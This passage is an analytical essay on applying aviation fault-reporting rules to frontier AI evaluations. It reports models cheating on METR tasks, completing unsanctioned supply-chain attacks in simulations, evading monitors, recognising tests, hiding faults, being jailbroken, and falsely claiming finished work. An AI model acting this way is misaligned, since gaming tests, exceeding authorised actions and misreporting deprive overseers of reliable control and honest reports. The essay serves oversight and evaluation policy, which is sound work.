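GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't get a robust figure for its time horizon. By EASA's reasoning, a company shouldn't call this a Process problem just because the evaluator's method failed without showing that the model was dangerous. EASA rejects that argument for a requirement that a company hasn't completely verified, and says that choosing Significant or Functional instead puts more emphasis on completing the verification.

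The comparison with aviation needs a requirement, and a time horizon is only a measurement, but METR wanted it as evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. If OpenAI had required that the model not be capable of this, METR's test would have left the requirement incompletely verified. The class of that problem would depend on what might happen if the model did have the capability, so it would probably be Significant.

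OpenAI could still justify the release by citing METR's conclusion, based on other evidence, that the model could not fully automate research. A reviewer would then ask how much of that conclusion depends on the new model following the long-term trend.

The company in the earlier example could run the missing tests on its fuel computer, but METR would need either new tasks without flaws that the model could exploit or a reliable way to stop the model from exploiting such flaws. The cheating also needs its own entry. It isn't a Process problem either, because the model's behaviour spoiled the test and might also spoil a customer's tests.

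### A finding made with the safeguards off

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, but it tested the model without its cyber classifiers. Under the aviation rules, OpenAI could take those classifiers into account when it chose a class for the problem, because it controls them. It could also count the monitoring system that looks for unauthorised actions.

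OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards work against this particular fault. If they stopped 99 out of every 100 attacks, roughly three in every 1,000 runs of the same kind would still end in a completed attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often customers give Astra work that resembles AISI's simulations and how much damage each attack could do.

The 99 percent figure is invented, and getting a real one would require repeating the simulations with the safeguards on. Until someone does that, OpenAI should classify the problem as Significant, as the hypothetical aircraft manufacturer did with the display fault before the rig tests.

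The manufacturer also had to confirm that the monitor did not share the display's faulty timer. An AI monitor can have a similar weakness if the model can hide actions from it, and OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A retest would therefore be more convincing if AISI also looked for attacks the monitor had missed.

A lower class would apply only where the safeguards are in place. If a developer gives selected customers a version with fewer filters, the original class should apply to that version. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Recording one class with safeguards and another without would make this clear, and AISI's test already provides evidence for the class without safeguards.

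### A fix nobody has retested

After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. In aviation, a problem counts as resolved only once somebody has verified the fix. Unless OpenAI tried AISI's jailbreak against the final safeguards and saw it fail, the problem was still unresolved at release and couldn't have been closed.

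The aviation definitions don't require the person who found the fault to verify the fix. A company's own engineers can verify it, and its own board can then close the report. So an AI developer could follow the aviation rules without having the evaluator check the fix. Anthropic might have met that standard with Claude Opus 4 by changing the model after Apollo's warning and testing the final version itself.

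That rule is reasonable for a fuel gauge, because an engineer can cut the power again and see whether the gauge goes blank, and it makes little difference who does it. But a change to an AI model's safeguards might block the wording of one jailbreak and miss a close variant, and finding the variant takes much the same skill as finding the original. A retest by the evaluator therefore matters more for an AI model than it would in most aircraft projects.

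A problem's wording can also determine whether the developer ever closes it. A developer can easily close "AISI's third jailbreak gets past the safeguards" once that jailbreak fails. But "An expert can find a universal jailbreak within hours" would have stayed open for GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The aviation rule about technical causes supports the broader wording, since jailbreaks that keep reappearing probably have a common cause.

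### Where the procedure breaks down

Aviation engineers can classify a fault because they have already agreed how bad each failure would be. AI developers and evaluators have no equivalent scale. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes what a model can do, not how much harm a particular fault would cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm, but only the most severe. For harms between a few hours of lost work and more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, two companies could reasonably grade the same finding quite differently.

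An aircraft system also has a limited job. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking an applicant what task its AI system supports, where the boundaries of its use lie and what nobody should use it for. A developer of a general-purpose model could answer the last question with a list of banned uses. It would struggle with the first two, because customers keep finding new tasks for the model.

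According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that the data used to build a model must cover the whole range of valid inputs. The FAA calls a model's output "unintended behaviour" when the input falls outside the conditions the developer designed the model for. Engineers can set those limits for a tool that suggests a cruising altitude, but a chatbot accepts almost any text. No collection of tests can cover its inputs, so nobody can list every input that triggers a problem, and most of its worst behaviour would occur within its normal use.

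A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Aviation has a related concern about neural networks, which engineers train on powerful computers and then convert to run on the small ones in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an EASA objective that requires a company to show that the conversion doesn't degrade the network's behaviour, which it can do by giving both versions the same inputs. That comparison wouldn't help with a model that reacts to signs of being tested, because the inputs themselves would reveal the test. A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens any claim that a problem is resolved, because training meant to correct a fault could teach the model to hide it from testers.

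The aviation procedure also needs an authority to give approval, which AI lacks. The European code and the Californian law both call for reports, but neither makes a release wait for someone's approval. The 737 MAX's missing alert shows the risk of having no independent approval, since the only person who reviewed Boeing's decision on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing.

The reporting rules would still work without an authority, though, because an aircraft company's summary report goes mainly to the other companies that a problem affects. An AI developer could send the same kind of report to the businesses that build products on its model. Those businesses would find it most useful because they control many of the safeguards and know what would happen if the model failed.

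### Aviation's own rules for machine learning

Aircraft companies are starting to use neural networks too, and their standards bodies have had to decide what counts as a known fault in one. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the subject, which is writing a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, treats a machine-learning model as ordinary software once it is deployed. A model that the company has shown to be correct can qualify even if some of its problem reports are still open, while an incorrect model can't qualify at all.

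A neural network could therefore fly with known problems, as other software can. But the committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and with "error acceptance". The approved design therefore includes some wrong answers, and a company has to separate these from the faults it should report.

EASA's definition of *learning assurance*, its version of development assurance for machine learning, makes the same allowance but adds that the result must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The FAA has similarly told industry that applicants will need to define requirements for a model's *expected error*, a statistical measure of how far off its predictions are, and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

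An invented example shows why an average isn't enough. A company requires its runway detector to miss no more than 3 percent of runways. In a test with 1,000 images it misses 20, or 2 percent, so it meets the requirement. But 12 of the 20 misses are among the 40 images of wet runways at dusk, so in those conditions it misses 30 percent. The company now knows of a fault and what triggers it, and should arguably write a problem report even though the average is acceptable. The committee's presentation doesn't explain when a group of misses like this requires a report.

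The evidence on GPT-5.5 follows the same pattern. The average from OpenAI's own coding work was reassuring, but the rate of false claims was high on Apollo's one impossible task. Both results can be accurate if impossible tasks are rare in everyday work, but then the customers most likely to meet the problem wouldn't see it in the average. OpenAI had not published a threshold for false claims, so nobody could check whether either result was within the error it had decided to accept.

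The first edition of the standard is also limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and it goes only up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for the more critical Levels A and B. The first edition doesn't cover information security or human factors either. A later edition is supposed to add more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers of frontier models rely heavily on that technique, so the first edition would exclude their models even if an aircraft maker wanted one for a minor task.

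The work is also late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025. It planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The page also listed three supporting documents with a target of June 2027, one of which will cover what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

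On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace reported was due in 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

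EASA would deal with many errors by watching for them after approval. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. A model couldn't keep learning in service, so a company that wanted to correct an error would retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change. EASA would also initially limit how critical a function an AI system could perform.

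A company justifies an open problem before approval, using its best judgement of how often the trigger will occur. With this monitoring, the company could use service records to check that judgement, which the rules on open problems don't provide for. It would need to measure the particular fault as well as average performance.

EASA has also been extending its *concept papers*, which tell companies what it expects before formal rules exist. The second issue, from March 2024, covered machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA warned that the objectives were not yet definitive guidance and that it is hard to ensure, among other things, the absence of "unintended behaviour". In a proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. The programme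 for its AI conference that September included large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as an emerging technology.

The existing guidance on open problems makes no exception for neural networks, so a Level C network with a known fault would seem to need the same report as any other software.

### The case for and against borrowing

Pilots, engineers and regulators have been arguing about how far aviation's ordinary rules can govern machine learning in aircraft. Their main arguments also apply to frontier models.

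The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding. By that reasoning, if a supplier has to explain an altitude that stays on the screen for eight seconds, a developer should have to explain why it released a model that attacked outside systems in simulations. Even a one-page entry for each finding would have shown which findings a developer had accepted without stating a reason, and which fixes an evaluator couldn't check.

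The association, however, considers "black box" systems, whose reasoning people can't follow, unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. A frontier model would fail that test before anyone reviewed its open problems. A developer could still benefit from adopting the reports without the rest of the standard, but it couldn't claim that its model was as safe as certified aircraft software.

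Some evidence suggests that existing procedures can cover neural networks. Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small one to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, and it agreed with the FAA on how to show that the network complied with the regulations. The FAA didn't relax its standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that companies can certify new algorithms under existing processes. But one of them works for Collins, and the project was an easy case. The tool was Level D, the pilot could ignore its advice, and the network replaced a conventional algorithm that engineers could presumably compare it with. The guidance on open problems wouldn't apply to a Level D tool on its own.

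Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe the main difficulty with applying aviation's standards to AI models. The standards assume that engineers specify what a system should do, trace each requirement to the code and test the result. But a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, and much of it was never specified. EASA agrees that such behaviour can be hard to describe fully through requirements. Without a requirement, it may be unclear whether a strange answer is a fault.

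This is a serious objection to copying the whole of DO-178C, but a weaker one to adopting only its problem reports. A developer can require a model to stay within its authorised scope, or to tell the truth about whether it has finished a task, without specifying everything the model should say. OpenAI already tests for both. It could treat each departure from these requirements as a problem, and leave odd behaviour that no requirement covers to an evaluator's judgement.

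A stronger objection is that a list of known problems leaves out the faults nobody has found. An aircraft company's list is informative because the company has searched thoroughly for other problems, partly by measuring how much of the code its tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is almost useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. A developer might therefore give excellent reasons for accepting ten known problems in a model that has hundreds of unknown ones, and the list could make customers more confident than they should be.

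The best reply is that the objection limits what a list can prove but doesn't excuse a developer from answering the findings on it. A customer who learns that GPT-5.5 may falsely report that it has finished a task can start checking its work, however many other faults remain. But the objection counts against using a short list, or one whose every item has been justified, as evidence that a model is ready for release.

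Similarly, the FAA thinks the committee's draft standard puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a model and too little on evaluating the finished product, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Apollo, METR and AISI evaluate finished models, often with only a limited view of how they were developed. If the FAA is right, frontier developers can learn more from how aviation makes companies respond to a fault in the finished product than from its long lists of development objectives.

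EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that they didn't need to copy one regulatory model unchanged, and that its work might be more useful as a source of common questions and terms. One question it suggested is what documents, audit access and test evidence an authority needs, and which parts of the evidence call for independent assessment. An agreed answer to that question would have helped METR before it signed its non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI.
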